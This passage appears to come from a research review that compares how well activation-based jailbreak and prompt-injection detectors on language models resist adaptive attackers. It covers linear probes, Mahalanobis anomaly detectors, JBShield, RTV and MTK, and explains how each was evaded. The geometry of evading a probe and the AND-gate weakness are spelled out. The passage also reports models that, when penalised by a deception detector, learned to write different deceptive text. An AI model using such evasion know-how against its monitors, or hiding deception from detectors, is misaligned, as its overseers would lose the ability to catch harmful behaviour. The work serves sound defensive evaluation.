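| SaP | Trained | 3% | 1% | 73% to 41% |

The two trained detectors had the highest and the lowest false-alarm rates. HSF flagged 32% of these harmless prompts and only 38% of the attacks, so it seems to react mostly to alarming language.

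Zhang and colleagues' ratings are the reverse of their measurements in the same work. They rate HSF and Gradient Cuff as robust to such prompts and the other three as not robust, but those three had the fewest false alarms.

HiddenDetect's 6% may understate how often it flags harmless prompts. The team tested it only on OR-Bench prompts that the model had answered, arguing that no internal detector could be expected to pass a prompt the model refuses. This excludes many of the prompts that a detector of suppressed refusals would be most likely to flag wrongly. On harmless prompts with alarming combinations of text and images, HiddenDetect flagged 23% on LLaVA and 12% on Qwen-VL. JailDAM, an anomaly detector based on reconstruction error, flagged 27% and 21%.

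The last column does suggest a difference between the kinds. Adding harmless examples lowered recall by 15 and 32 percentage points for the trained detectors, but by only 3 to 5 for the others. This makes sense, because new labels can move a trained classifier's whole boundary, while the other detectors have much less to refit. But the comparison includes only two trained detectors, so this is a hint at best, and it concerns the recall lost in reducing false alarms rather than resistance to attack.

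### The same detectors against three types of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also attacked Llama-2 and Vicuna but proposed no detector of their own, so they had no favourite. Their seven safeguards include five that can block a prompt outright:

- a likelihood filter, which flags a prompt if any short stretch of it is improbable text
- a token-anomaly statistic, which looks for odd strings without using a model
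- two linear probes, one on an early layer and one on a middle layer
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters.

The token-anomaly statistic and the guard model don't use the target model's internals, so they serve as baselines. Every detector except the guard model, which outputs yes or no, had a threshold set to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

The team used 100 harmful requests in three forms. The "fluent" attacks wrapped each request in readable sentences, and the attacker could check candidate prompts against the exact detector in use. The "suffix" attack added the same odd string to every request, without adapting to any detector. The "plain" requests were unmodified. The table shows the share of requests each detector blocked.

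| Detector | Kind | Vicuna: fluent | Vicuna: suffix | Vicuna: plain | Llama-2: fluent | Llama-2: suffix | Llama-2: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Unsupervised | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Unsupervised | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe, early layer | Trained | 0% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Probe, middle layer | Trained | 0% | 22% | 89% | 49% | 93% | 94% |
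| Guard model | Trained | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The ranking of detectors in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests depended on the attack. The unsupervised likelihood filter was perfect against the suffix attack and clearly better than either probe, but the middle-layer probe was far better than the filter on plain requests. Against fluent attacks on Vicuna, the four detectors other than the guard model blocked nothing.

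The team also found that fluent attacks got harmful answers from Vicuna 74% of the time with no safeguard, 72% with the likelihood filter, 73% with the middle-layer probe and 75% with the early-layer probe. Each figure comes from 300 attempts, so the differences are well within chance, and neither kind of detector had a measurable effect. This is probably the cleanest comparison of the two kinds so far, because the model, the requests and the intended false-positive rate were the same.

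This result is weaker evidence of how much an attacker gains by knowing the detector. The team also tested the middle-layer probe on 700 fluent prompts from searches run without regard to the probe, and it blocked only 30. On Vicuna, fluent wording alone was nearly enough to evade the probe.

### Why the probe did better on Llama-2

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the middle-layer probe's 49% on Llama-2, the only apparent success for an internal detector against an informed attacker, came from requests for which the search had found no prompt that passed the probe. The probe caught none of the attacks that the search had marked as ready. (Their table gives 49%, but their text counts 48 blocked requests out of 100.)

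Even with no safeguard, the same search got a harmful answer on only 1 of those 48 requests. The probe may have made some of them harder to attack, but the experiment can't show it because Llama-2's own refusals already stopped nearly all of them.

Overall, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 15% of the time with no safeguard and 30% of the time with the middle-layer probe. The rate was higher with the probe because the searches against each safeguard continued from the results of the undefended search, which gave them more chances to succeed, not because the probe helped the attacker. Such a large effect from extra searching suggests that the attacker was far from the limit of what was possible on Llama-2, and a more persistent one might have reduced the probe's 49% as well.

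The probe's result on Vicuna is clearer. It scored attacked prompts an average of 66 points lower than the same requests in plain form. The highest score among the 300 attacked prompts was −10.5, against a threshold of −5.2, so lowering the threshold slightly would have caught none of them.

Lowering the threshold would also have blocked more harmless prompts, and it was already too low for many users. Although the team set it to block 1% of ordinary instructions, it blocked 26% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful test requests. The likelihood filter blocked none of those. The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64), so it had mainly learned to recognise topics or styles.

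The guard model's strong results also depended on the attack. In a second test, a language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It tried about a thirtieth as many candidates as the first search, but it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the fluent attacks. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard model gave almost no protection. It succeeded 24% of the time against the likelihood filter and 21% against each of the two probes.

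### Other trained detectors under attack

Three other works from 2026 attacked trained detectors but no unsupervised ones, so their results can't be used to compare the two kinds. They do show how widely results vary among trained detectors.

Two of them concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a linear probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B, a newer model than Llama-2. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the probe caught every ordinary injection but only 47.5% of those from a white-box attacker, and the model still followed the hidden instructions. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/40, so the test may have used as few as 40 prompts.

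*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two linear probes that read attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. An "existence" probe estimates whether the text contains an injection, and a "breach" probe estimates whether the model will obey it. The system rejects an input only if both scores are high. The team gave an attacker access to the probes' scores on Qwen3-8B and ran two kinds of attack against each probe, with 50 samples for each pairing of attack and probe.

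In three of the four combinations, the system blocked every successful injection. It did worst against a direct attack on the breach probe, where 45 of 50 injections succeeded and the system caught 33 of them. The other 12 got through, or 24% of all attempts. Recall fell from 94.0% to 73.3%, though with so few samples the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. Only 0.6% of ordinary injections had got through, but most ordinary injections would have failed even without the system. If recall had stayed at 94%, about 5% of the stronger attacks would have got through, so the rest of the 24% comes from the loss of recall.

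*BASIS* also compares its trained existence probe with Attention Tracker, which needs no training. Both reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested, but Qin and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on their own system. Running the same attacks on Attention Tracker would have been a near-ideal test of whether training makes any difference under attack, because the two detectors use similar attention signals.

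The third detector failed on one type of prompt and held up on another. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained a small classifier that reads a prompt one token at a time and updates a running summary. Its inputs are the fixed vectors that Mamba-130M, a very small language model, assigns to tokens before its first layer. It is only barely an internal detector, because it can't use anything the model's layers compute from the text.

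On 30 direct harmful requests, an attacker who could only query the classifier's score evaded it 28 times (93%), and a white-box attacker evaded it every time. Neither attacker succeeded on requests wrapped in a jailbreak template, such as a role-play. Thapliyal suggests that a template spreads the harmful signal over many tokens, so changing a few of them does not remove it. If that's right, the result depends on how much of the prompt the attacker is willing to change. These figures measure only evasion, not whether a model would give a harmful answer to the altered request.

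The classifier's default threshold was also unrealistic, because it flagged 56% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine. A higher threshold reduced this to 1% and still caught 99% of unaltered attacks, but the adaptive tests used the default. Raising the threshold would make evasion easier, because the attacker wouldn't have to lower the score as far, and the result for templated prompts might no longer be zero.

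Thapliyal also ran a different white-box attack, which made small changes directly to the input vectors of 20 direct requests. It lowered the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675 and never evaded the classifier. A designer who tested only this attack could have mistakenly reported perfect robustness to an attacker with full access, and many designers of image detectors made the same kind of mistake.

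### Kind, attack or model?

In the worst white-box test of each detector, recall ranged from 0% to 73% for the trained internal detectors and was 0% for the two untrained ones, HiddenDetect and GradSafe. The highest figures come from prompt injection on newer models, and nobody tested an untrained detector in those conditions, so the difference is not good evidence that training helps. When Zhang and colleagues tested the four detectors on Llama-2 under matching conditions, recall differed more between detectors of the same kind than between the averages of the two kinds.

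Using more attack prompts wouldn't solve this, because the comparison needs more detectors. Suppose both trained detectors had beaten both untrained ones in the tests on Llama-2. If the labels "trained" and "untrained" were assigned at random, two of each, one kind would still take the top two places in 2 of the 6 possible assignments, or a third of the time. With four detectors of each kind, such a perfect split would occur by chance in 2 of 70 assignments, or about 3% of the time.

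The attack and the model have clearer effects. The likelihood filter went from 100% to 0% when the attack changed. All four detectors tested by Zhang and colleagues had higher joint evasion on Vicuna than on Llama-2, with averages of 88% and 60%. The middle-layer probe in the other team's study also did better on Llama-2. A likely reason is that fewer prompts can overcome both Llama-2's strong refusals and the detector.

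The false-positive rate can even reverse a ranking. Against the ordinary attack in Zhang and colleagues' study, HiddenDetect caught 52% at 1% false positives and HSF caught 19%. At 0.1% false positives, HSF was ahead by 12% to 3%. (The last pair is shaky, since 0.1% of the 500 harmless prompts in a typical test of theirs is half a prompt.)

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little difference when the attacker has everything. Apart from a rescaling, HiddenDetect's score for an activation $h$ is

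$$r^\top (W h) = (W^\top r)^\top h,$$

where $W$ is the model's vocabulary matrix and $r$ marks the refusal words. This is the dot product of $h$ with a fixed vector, $W^\top r$, so HiddenDetect is in effect a linear probe at each layer. The weights come from a list of words instead of labelled examples, but a white-box attacker has them either way.

### Who ran the tests, and on what

Zhang and colleagues compared the four detectors with their own, MTK, whose recall under attack was 76% on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Designers have an incentive to attack rival detectors harder than their own. This matters much more when a detector survives than when it fails, because the attacker may not have tried hard enough, whereas an attack that gets harmful output past a correctly built detector shows that it is vulnerable, whoever found the attack.

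A comparison can also be unfair if a competing detector is set up badly. Zhang and colleagues used the settings that each detector's designers recommended, but those may not suit other models. They say that the layers most relevant to safety vary between models, yet they kept HiddenDetect's published range of layers. HiddenDetect worked well against ordinary attacks, so a poor setup probably doesn't explain its failure. This is less clear for GradSafe. Across ten families of ordinary jailbreaks, it averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on Llama-2 but 0.38 on Vicuna, which is worse than guessing.

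Tehabsim and colleagues were more cautious in their comparison of non-adaptive attacks. They labelled it "Not a ranking of detectors" because they had adapted HiddenDetect themselves and written their own version of GradSafe for every model except Llama-2.

The choice of models also limits these results. Llama-2 and Vicuna have 7 billion parameters and are three years old, and the newer Qwen3 models in the injection tests are also small. Results on current frontier models could differ in either direction. Stronger safety training might leave attackers fewer options, as it seems to on Llama-2. But a more capable model can understand more kinds of disguised request, which gives attackers more ways to get a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their results may not hold for frontier models or for attacks spread over several turns.

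The comparisons also don't test an attacker who lacks full access to the detector and has to build a copy, the case where the two kinds should differ most. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker full access, and Alotaibi and Ahmed let theirs check candidates against the deployed detector, so neither team measured how much secrecy helps. Thapliyal did measure this for one trained classifier, and hiding everything except the score stopped the attacker on 2 of 30 prompts.

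## Does evading one kind also evade the other?

A provider that runs a probe alongside an anomaly detector hopes that an attack built to evade one will still set off the other. An attack that evades both is said to transfer. In the main study of transfer on language models, attacks on anomaly detectors transferred to probes that read the prompt, but attacks on probes did not transfer to anomaly detectors. This result is consistent with the geometry of the two detectors but does not follow from it, and some later findings fit the result poorly.

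### What each detector leaves free

A linear probe limits how far an activation can move in one direction and ignores every other direction. A Mahalanobis detector limits movement in all directions, but only loosely in any one of them. Suppose ordinary activations have 100 entries, each independently following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The probe's score is the first entry, $h_1$, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from the mean:

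$$D(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} h_i^2$$

At a 1% false positive rate, the probe raises an alarm when $h_1 > 2.33$ and the distance test raises one when $D > 135.8$. The table gives the recall of both detectors on harmful requests that shift only the first two entries of the average activation and leave the spread of the activations unchanged.

| Shift in entries 1 and 2 | Probe recall | Distance test recall |
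|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | over 99% | 49% |
| (0, 10) | 1% | over 99% |
| (4, 0) | 95% | 12% |
| (6, 8) | over 99% | over 99% |
| (2.4, 3.2) | 53% | 12% |
| (0, 8) | 1% | 91% |

With a shift of 4 along the first entry, 88% of requests pass the distance test, but the probe catches 95%. A shift of 6 along the same entry raises the average squared distance from 100 to 136, almost exactly the threshold, so the distance test catches about half of the requests, while the probe catches nearly all of them. A shift of 10 along the second entry doubles the average squared distance, so the distance test catches nearly every request, but the probe does no better than its false-positive rate.

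Passing the anomaly test therefore doesn't imply passing the probe. If $D \le 135.8$, all that follows about the first entry is that

$$|h_1| \le \sqrt{135.8} \approx 11.7,$$

which is five times the probe's threshold. The distance test could guarantee a pass on the probe only with a threshold below $2.33^2 \approx 5.4$, and it would then flag practically all ordinary traffic.

The gap between the distance test and the probe grows with the number of entries. The distance test catches a harmful shift half the time if the shift's length is about 4 when the test covers 15 entries, 6 when it covers 100, and 15 when it covers 4,096. The probe catches a shift half the time if the shift measures 2.33 along the probe's direction, regardless of the number of entries.

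### Transfer could run in either direction

Both detectors catch a request at (6, 8). If an attacker could shrink the whole shift to 40% of its length, to (2.4, 3.2), the distance test's recall would drop to 12% and the probe's to 53%. If the attacker cancelled only the first entry, leaving (0, 8), the probe would miss 99% of requests, but the distance test would still catch 91%. In this example, evading the distance test also partly evades the probe, but evading the probe helps very little against the distance test.

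The result reverses for a request that starts at (6, 0). Cancelling the first entry hides the request from both detectors. Shrinking the shift to 4 gets it past the distance test, but the probe's recall stays at 95%.

The direction of transfer depends on where harmful activations lie relative to ordinary ones, and on how far an attacker can move them before the model stops giving a harmful answer. The detectors' formulas don't determine either of these, so researchers have to measure transfer on a real model.

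### What happened on a real model

Bailey and colleagues measured how often attacks both get harmful output and evade a detector, mainly on Llama-3-8B. They looked for obfuscated activations, which a detector classifies as harmless even though the model is behaving harmfully. Against probes trained to recognise harmful content, their attacks could cut recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of attempts still got harmful output. The probes caught none of these attempts, so the joint evasion rate is also 90%.

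Attacks on anomaly detectors also worked against probes that read the prompt, but attacks on probes did not work against anomaly detectors. Probes that read the response resisted attacks better than probes that read the prompt. On a harder task, writing SQL database queries, evading the detectors made the model perform worse.

In their 2024 preprint, Bailey and colleagues concluded from these results that activations are "highly malleable". They are more cautious in the version published at ICLR in 2026, where they call the results "nuanced" and give the more robust probes and the loss of performance as much prominence as the successful attacks.

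The fall to 0% also comes from an unusually powerful attacker, who could directly set the model's numerical inputs instead of typing text. Attackers restricted to real text evaded the detectors only partially, in a test with 20 requests per detector, so each request changes recall by five percentage points. Ordinary users of a hosted model have even less access than those text-only attackers. However, the probes generally caught comparable attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so most of the drop came from adapting to the detector rather than from jailbreaking alone.

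Bailey and colleagues speculate that the asymmetry is geometric. A harmful activation has to lie close to ordinary ones to pass an anomaly detector, and a probe will usually classify that region as harmless. But an activation can pass a probe anywhere on the harmless side of the boundary, even very far from ordinary activations, as in the table's (6, 8) case but not its (6, 0) case.

A second experiment, in which the attacker controlled the model's training, reproduced half of this asymmetry. A model trained to evade only anomaly detectors also at least partly evaded probes applied to the prompt. Bailey and colleagues trained no model against probes alone, so the evidence for the other direction comes only from the first experiment. The two experiments used the same base model and many of the same detectors, so they are not fully independent.

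### Why reading the response helps

In a model with 32 layers, a probe that reads the last token of the prompt gets 32 activations, while one that reads a 200-token response gets 6,400. To evade the second probe, the attacker has to keep the combined score low across all 6,400. The model also has to continue the harmful text it has partly written, so its activations presumably have to carry some information about the content. It may need to represent less before it has written anything.

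Weak anomaly detectors may explain part of the result. Bailey and colleagues suggest that better anomaly detectors for responses might have produced more transfer. An attack on a weak anomaly detector doesn't have to bring the activations very close to ordinary ones, so it is less likely to evade a probe by accident.

### Transfer needs a baseline

A detector that misses an attack built against another detector might have missed it anyway. A fair measure of transfer from detector $A$ to detector $B$ subtracts what $B$ misses when nobody adapts to either:

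$$T_{A \to B} = m_B(\text{attacks on } A) - m_B(\text{ordinary attacks}),$$

where $m_B$ is the share of attacks that $B$ misses at a fixed false-positive rate. If $B$ misses 95% of ordinary attacks and 97% of attacks on $A$, then $T$ is only 2 percentage points, however bad 97% looks.

*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) is the main counterexample to the asymmetry. It found that a Mahalanobis detector fitted afterwards did not reliably catch a model that had learned to evade a probe. This looks like evasion transferring from a probe to an anomaly detector, whereas Bailey and colleagues found no transfer in that direction. One suggested reason is that the researchers had first removed the model's safety training, so its harmful activations may not have been unusual to begin with.

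The researchers also ran a detector of the same kind on two families of ordinary jailbreaks as a baseline. It caught 64% and 89% of them at a 5% false positive rate, but under 1% at a 1% false positive rate. Since this kind of detector misses almost all ordinary jailbreaks at the stricter threshold, its failure at strict thresholds is weak evidence about whether evading one kind of detector also evades the other. The result still counts against using such a detector as a backstop.

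In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a study of image classifiers, an attack on one Mahalanobis detector reduced both its recall and that of a second Mahalanobis detector to zero. This transfer is unsurprising because the two detectors read the same activations and differ only in whether they fit one covariance matrix for all image classes or one for each class. A third anomaly detector, which compares the angles between activations instead of scaled distances, flagged none of the attacks even before anyone adapted them. Similarity between two detectors' formulas and inputs may therefore predict transfer better than whether both count as unsupervised.

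Evading one detector can make an attack easier for another to catch. In *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, Mosafer (2026) found that in small language models, attacks that got past a trained detector were caught by simple threshold tests that the attacker could otherwise evade. A provider running both kinds of detector would want this result, but it comes from a single study with unusual measurements.

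### Can many activations produce the same behaviour?

Bailey and colleagues hypothesise that their attacks succeed because language models can represent a concept, or carry out a behaviour, with many different activations. Two of their findings support this. They found harmful activations among the ordinary ones, and they kept finding new harmful activations that evaded a probe even after retraining it dozens of times.

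Research on refusal supports the same conclusion. Earlier work had described a single direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cone with several dimensions, which contains infinitely many such directions. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, so redundancy may increase with model size.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found something similar in models' weights. Two methods each picked the 1% of neurons that seemed most important for refusal. Across four models, each selection shared only about 6% to 11% of its neurons with the other (3% to 6% of all the neurons in either), compared with 1% by chance. Yet either selection was enough to install refusal.

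However, both findings are about refusing, and a jailbreaker needs the model to comply. Even if a model has many ways to refuse, that doesn't imply it has many ways to answer a harmful request while looking harmless. Having many ways to refuse might even help the defender, if an attacker has to suppress several independent signals and misses one that a detector uses.

Finding many directions also isn't enough to show that one probe can't cover them. Let $w$ be the probe's direction, with length 1, and let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that all produce the same behaviour. If each has a cosine similarity of $c$ with $w$, then Bessel's inequality gives

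$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top v_i)^2 = n c^2 \le 1.$$

With $c = 0.1$, there can be up to 100 such directions, all mutually orthogonal. A shift of length 40 along any of them moves the activation by 4 along $w$, where the probe in the earlier example catches 95%. The hypothesis requires harmful behaviour to continue after the component along $w$ is gone. A successful evasion test shows this, but only for the detector tested.

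A model may also evade a detector by changing what it writes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learned to deceive during training. Penalising a model for setting off a deception detector encouraged it to write different deceptive text, typically justifying what it had done, rather than to represent the same text differently. This isn't evidence that many activations support one behaviour, because the behaviour changed too. Even without the penalty, activations drifted away from what the detector could recognise, so a detector fitted before training can fail without an adversary.

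### What evasion costs the attacker

The model kept writing SQL as the detector covered more layers, but its queries were wrong more often. This counts against the version of the hypothesis in which every behaviour has many interchangeable activations, because the model could then evade the detector without getting worse at the task. Perhaps many activations can produce something that resembles SQL, but far fewer can produce correct queries.

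Another possibility is that the attack was weak. A search that has to satisfy two goals at once may do worse on both, and a better search might find activations that evade the detector without reducing performance. Bailey and colleagues leave this open. Their SQL model had only about 2 billion parameters, and they used SQL as a stand-in for harmful work because a computer can check whether a query returns the right answer.

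Even a small loss of accuracy from evading the detector could matter on long tasks. If a task takes ten steps that all have to be right, a model with 95% accuracy per step finishes 60% of the time. If evasion lowers the accuracy to 90%, the model finishes 35% of the time. The attacker can retry, but each attempt might set off an alarm. If the chance is 5% per attempt, ten attempts set off at least one alarm 40% of the time. (Both calculations assume that the steps and the attempts are independent.) The same loss of accuracy would hardly be noticeable for a request that needs only one short answer.

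The usual tests of harmfulness may be unreliable for measuring how much evasion degrades a response. A grader that judges whether a response is harmful may give the same mark to a working set of instructions and a subtly broken one. The test will then underestimate the loss in quality.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

One possible limit on evasion is how far activations can move. Bailey and colleagues tried to make a model's activations nearly perpendicular to their usual values while keeping its output the same, and failed. By the time the cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.3, which is typical of two unrelated prompts, the output was mostly incoherent.

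But an attacker doesn't need to go nearly that far. In the 100-entry example, take an activation with a first entry of 4 and a squared distance of 116. Setting its first entry to zero hides it from the probe completely, and the new activation still has a cosine similarity of

$$\sqrt{100/116} \approx 0.93$$

with the old one. Limits on large movements are therefore little comfort to someone relying on a single linear probe.

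A more damaging result would be a detector that nobody can evade without losing the harmful behaviour. To make this convincing, the detector's false-positive rate would have to be acceptable for a real service, and several kinds of attack would have to face the same trade-off, since a single attack may fail only because its search was weak. If retraining eventually stopped a probe from missing new attacks, that would also be evidence that the set of evasive activations is smaller than it now appears.

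A detector that monitors every layer would suit such a test, because covering more layers made evasion harder in the SQL experiment. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes an unsupervised detector of this kind. It measures how the last token's activation changes from each layer to the next, and combines the Mahalanobis distances of these changes into one score.

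On two of the four models tested, the detector cut the average success rate of seven published kinds of backdoor to below 1%. But it flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs, far more than most services could accept. Lowering that rate to 1% would require a higher threshold, which would make it easier for an attacker to keep a working backdoor below it.

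## Can an unsupervised statistic be made costly to evade?

In 2026, two teams proposed detectors that track a prompt across a model's layers, and both reported that fully informed attackers rarely got past them. Both detectors use plainly harmful requests, but not jailbreaks, as reference data, so they are only loosely unsupervised. An older detector, JBShield, had a similarly good record until another team attacked it harder, which is a reason for caution about the new results.

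### How JBShield went from 0% to 46%

JBShield scores the activation of a prompt's last token along two directions. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores are above a threshold. It is a supervised detector because the defender has to supply about 30 examples of each jailbreak family.

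In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran three kinds of adaptive attack on five models, with 50 prompts for each pairing of attack and model. No attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B, and the highest success rate on any model was 18%. The paper's text gives an average of 0.4% for one kind of attack, but its table implies 3.6%. The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading conference, and has its badge for working code. However, *Revisiting JBShield* points out that the paper doesn't describe the adaptive attacks in detail and that no code for them is public.

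*Revisiting JBShield* reports a new adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings. That figure excludes searches that produced no candidate prompt, and counting them as failures lowers it to about 43%. JBShield's second stage alters the model's activations to restore its refusal. With this stage on, the attack still succeeded 24% to 31% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples left the success rate between 44% and 64%.

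The weakness was that JBShield flagged a prompt only if both scores were high. Every attack prompt still scored above the jailbreak threshold, but almost none scored above the harmfulness threshold, so JBShield let them through.

The same researchers first tried an attack that ignored JBShield, and it succeeded only 1% to 6% of the time. That result alone would have seemed to confirm the original one. The original attacks were too weak, and chance can't explain the difference, because zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but not with 46%.

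### Fifteen numbers per prompt

*Revisiting JBShield* also proposes a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). The defender first computes a refusal direction $r_l$ at each of three layers (18, 25 and 32) from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For a new prompt $x$, RTV takes the activations $h_l^{(p)}(x)$ of the last five tokens at those layers and computes their cosine similarity to the refusal direction:

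$$F_{l,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_l,\, h_l^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

Three layers and five tokens give fifteen numbers, which the work calls a fingerprint. RTV measures the Mahalanobis distance from this fingerprint to two groups, the harmless prompts ($d_+$) and the plainly harmful ones ($d_-$), and takes the smaller distance as its score:

$$M(x) = \min\big(d_+(x),\, d_-(x)\big)$$

RTV therefore flags only prompts that resemble neither group. It lets plain harmful requests pass and relies on the model to refuse them, so it would offer little protection if the model readily answered them.

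Suppose the fingerprint had only one number, averaging 0.2 for harmless prompts and −0.2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A prompt at 0 would be four standard deviations from each group's average and would score 4. A prompt at 0.15 or −0.15 would score 1.

The prompts that evaded JBShield showed a similar pattern. At layer 18 they lay near zero, between the two groups, and by layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful side. RTV caught all 164 of them with the threshold set for 5% false positives, and 81% with it set for 1%. Its AUROC was 0.99. However, the researchers designed RTV after studying this attack, so RTV should do best on it.

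Nine older jailbreak families, with 50 prompts each, are a fairer test. RTV caught every prompt in five families and 58% to 96% in the other four, or about 90% overall. It needs little calibration data, since 20 prompts of each type were enough to catch at least 97% of the attacks on JBShield. But the calibration and test prompts came from the same two collections, so the false-positive rate on real users' prompts could be much higher.

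### What the 7% and the 13 times mean

The researchers next attacked RTV with full knowledge of the fingerprint, the reference data and the threshold. They tried two attacks on 100 prompts each, and counted an attempt as a success if the model gave a harmful answer and RTV raised no alarm. One attack succeeded 4% of the time and the other 7%. With so few prompts, the true rate for the more successful attack could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

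That attack took an average of 514.5 search steps per prompt, compared with 39.6 for the attack on JBShield, which gives the reported 13-fold increase. The two averages don't seem to treat searches that produced no candidate the same way. There were 12 of these among the 100 searches against JBShield. If they ran to the limit of 600 steps, they alone would bring the average to 72, so the 39.6 must leave them out. Including them gives about 107 steps per prompt, which reduces the increase to about fivefold.

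An attacker probably cares more about the total number of steps per success. On the same assumption, this was about 230 against JBShield and 7,350 against RTV, or 32 times as many. This makes RTV look better than the published figure does. But the successful searches against RTV took only 181 steps on average, so some prompts were fairly easy.

The attack itself has a more serious problem. The paper describes part of the attack's objective as rewarding fingerprints close to those of harmless prompts, but the printed formula rewards fingerprints far from them. If the experiments followed the formula, this part hindered evasion, and the 7% is weak evidence of what a competent attacker could do. In a pilot, the smallest of five weights on this part worked best, which could mean that the part was counterproductive or only that the larger weights were too strong. Until someone checks the code,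 it seems unwise to rely on the 7%.

### Do the attacker's goals conflict?

*Revisiting JBShield* attributes RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. The attacker must suppress the model's refusal signal to get a harmful answer, but must also keep that signal looking normal to avoid detection. If these goals do conflict, few prompts will achieve both, however long the attacker searches.

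But the model doesn't refuse harmless prompts, so their refusal signal is normally low. Suppressing the refusal signal should therefore make a harmful prompt look more like a harmless one. In the one-number example, the prompt at 0 stands out because its refusal signal is only half suppressed. At 0.15 the signal would be almost fully suppressed, and the prompt would pass.

The confusion may come from an inconsistent sign. The work defines the refusal direction as pointing from harmless prompts to harmful ones, yet in its measurements the harmless prompts have positive similarity and the harmful ones negative. This doesn't affect the detector, because reversing the sign of all fifteen numbers leaves every distance unchanged. But it undermines the argument that suppressing refusal lowers the similarity while matching harmless prompts requires raising it. If the sign is used consistently, both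 goals require changing the similarity in the same direction.

Evading the detector does conflict with getting a harmful answer for prompts that pass by resembling the harmful group, since the model would probably refuse them. If such conflicts limited the attacks, some prompts should have evaded RTV and then been refused, but all 11 prompts that evaded RTV got a harmful answer. About 95% of all attempts got one, so all 11 would get one 57% of the time even if evasion and compliance were unrelated.

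The argument also assumes that the model recognises the request as harmful. If a prompt disguises its purpose well enough, there may be no refusal to suppress. This would explain RTV's worst result, 58% recall on fluent jailbreaks written by another language model. *Revisiting JBShield* describes the activations of these prompts as inherently close to those of harmless ones.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) makes a similar argument for an image detector that combines random noise with a measure of how easily an image can be attacked. It calls the detector's two tests "mutually exclusive" because an attacker who does better on one should do worse on the other. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues cut the detection rate to zero. A conflict between two goals makes evasion harder only if no input satisfies both, and a designer's failure to find such an input is weak evidence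 that none exists.

### Ranking the neighbours

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), relies less directly on refusal. At every layer, it sorts its bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts by distance from the new prompt's last-token activation, then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts. This average is the new prompt's rank at that layer. It ranges from 5.5, when the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, to 805.5, when every harmful prompt is closer than any harmless one.

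A small example uses a bank of three harmless prompts (A, B and C) and three harmful ones (X, Y and Z), and averages the positions of the two nearest harmless prompts. For a jailbreak passing through four layers, the result might be:

| Layer | Bank, nearest first | Positions of the two nearest harmless prompts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, A, Z, B, C | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| 2 | X, Z, Y, B, A, C | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
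| 3 | A, X, B, Y, Z, C | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | B, A, C, X, Z, Y | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |

The jailbreak's sequence is (4, 4.5, 2, 1.5). A harmless prompt might give (1.5, 2, 1.5, 1.5), and a plain harmful request might give 4.5 at every layer. The jailbreak and the harmless prompt both have a value of 1.5 at the last layer, so a detector that read only that layer would miss the jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues report roughly this pattern in real jailbreaks, which start near the harmful prompts and end near the harmless ones, sometimes after moving back and forth.

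An isolation forest then tests whether the sequence is unusual. Here it consists of 500 decision trees built from the sequences of harmless prompts. Each tree repeatedly splits the sequences by whether their value at a randomly chosen layer is above or below a random cut-off. Unusual sequences end up alone after fewer splits, which gives them a higher anomaly score.

Suppose four harmless prompts have ranks of 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 3.5 at layer 1, and the jailbreak has a rank of 4. A random cut-off between 1.5 and 3.5 has a three in four chance of falling above 2, which separates the prompt at 3.5 from the other three. The jailbreak falls on the same side as that prompt, so a single split usually leaves it with only one other prompt.

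MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.94 against ordinary jailbreaks from ten families on four models. On one family, its recall was 93% at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

### How MTK did under attack

In the adaptive test that Zhang and colleagues considered strongest, MTK's recall was 76% on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Joint evasion was 17% and 13%, respectively, far below the averages for the four older detectors they tested. The threshold allowed 5% false positives, and one that allowed fewer would presumably catch fewer attacks.

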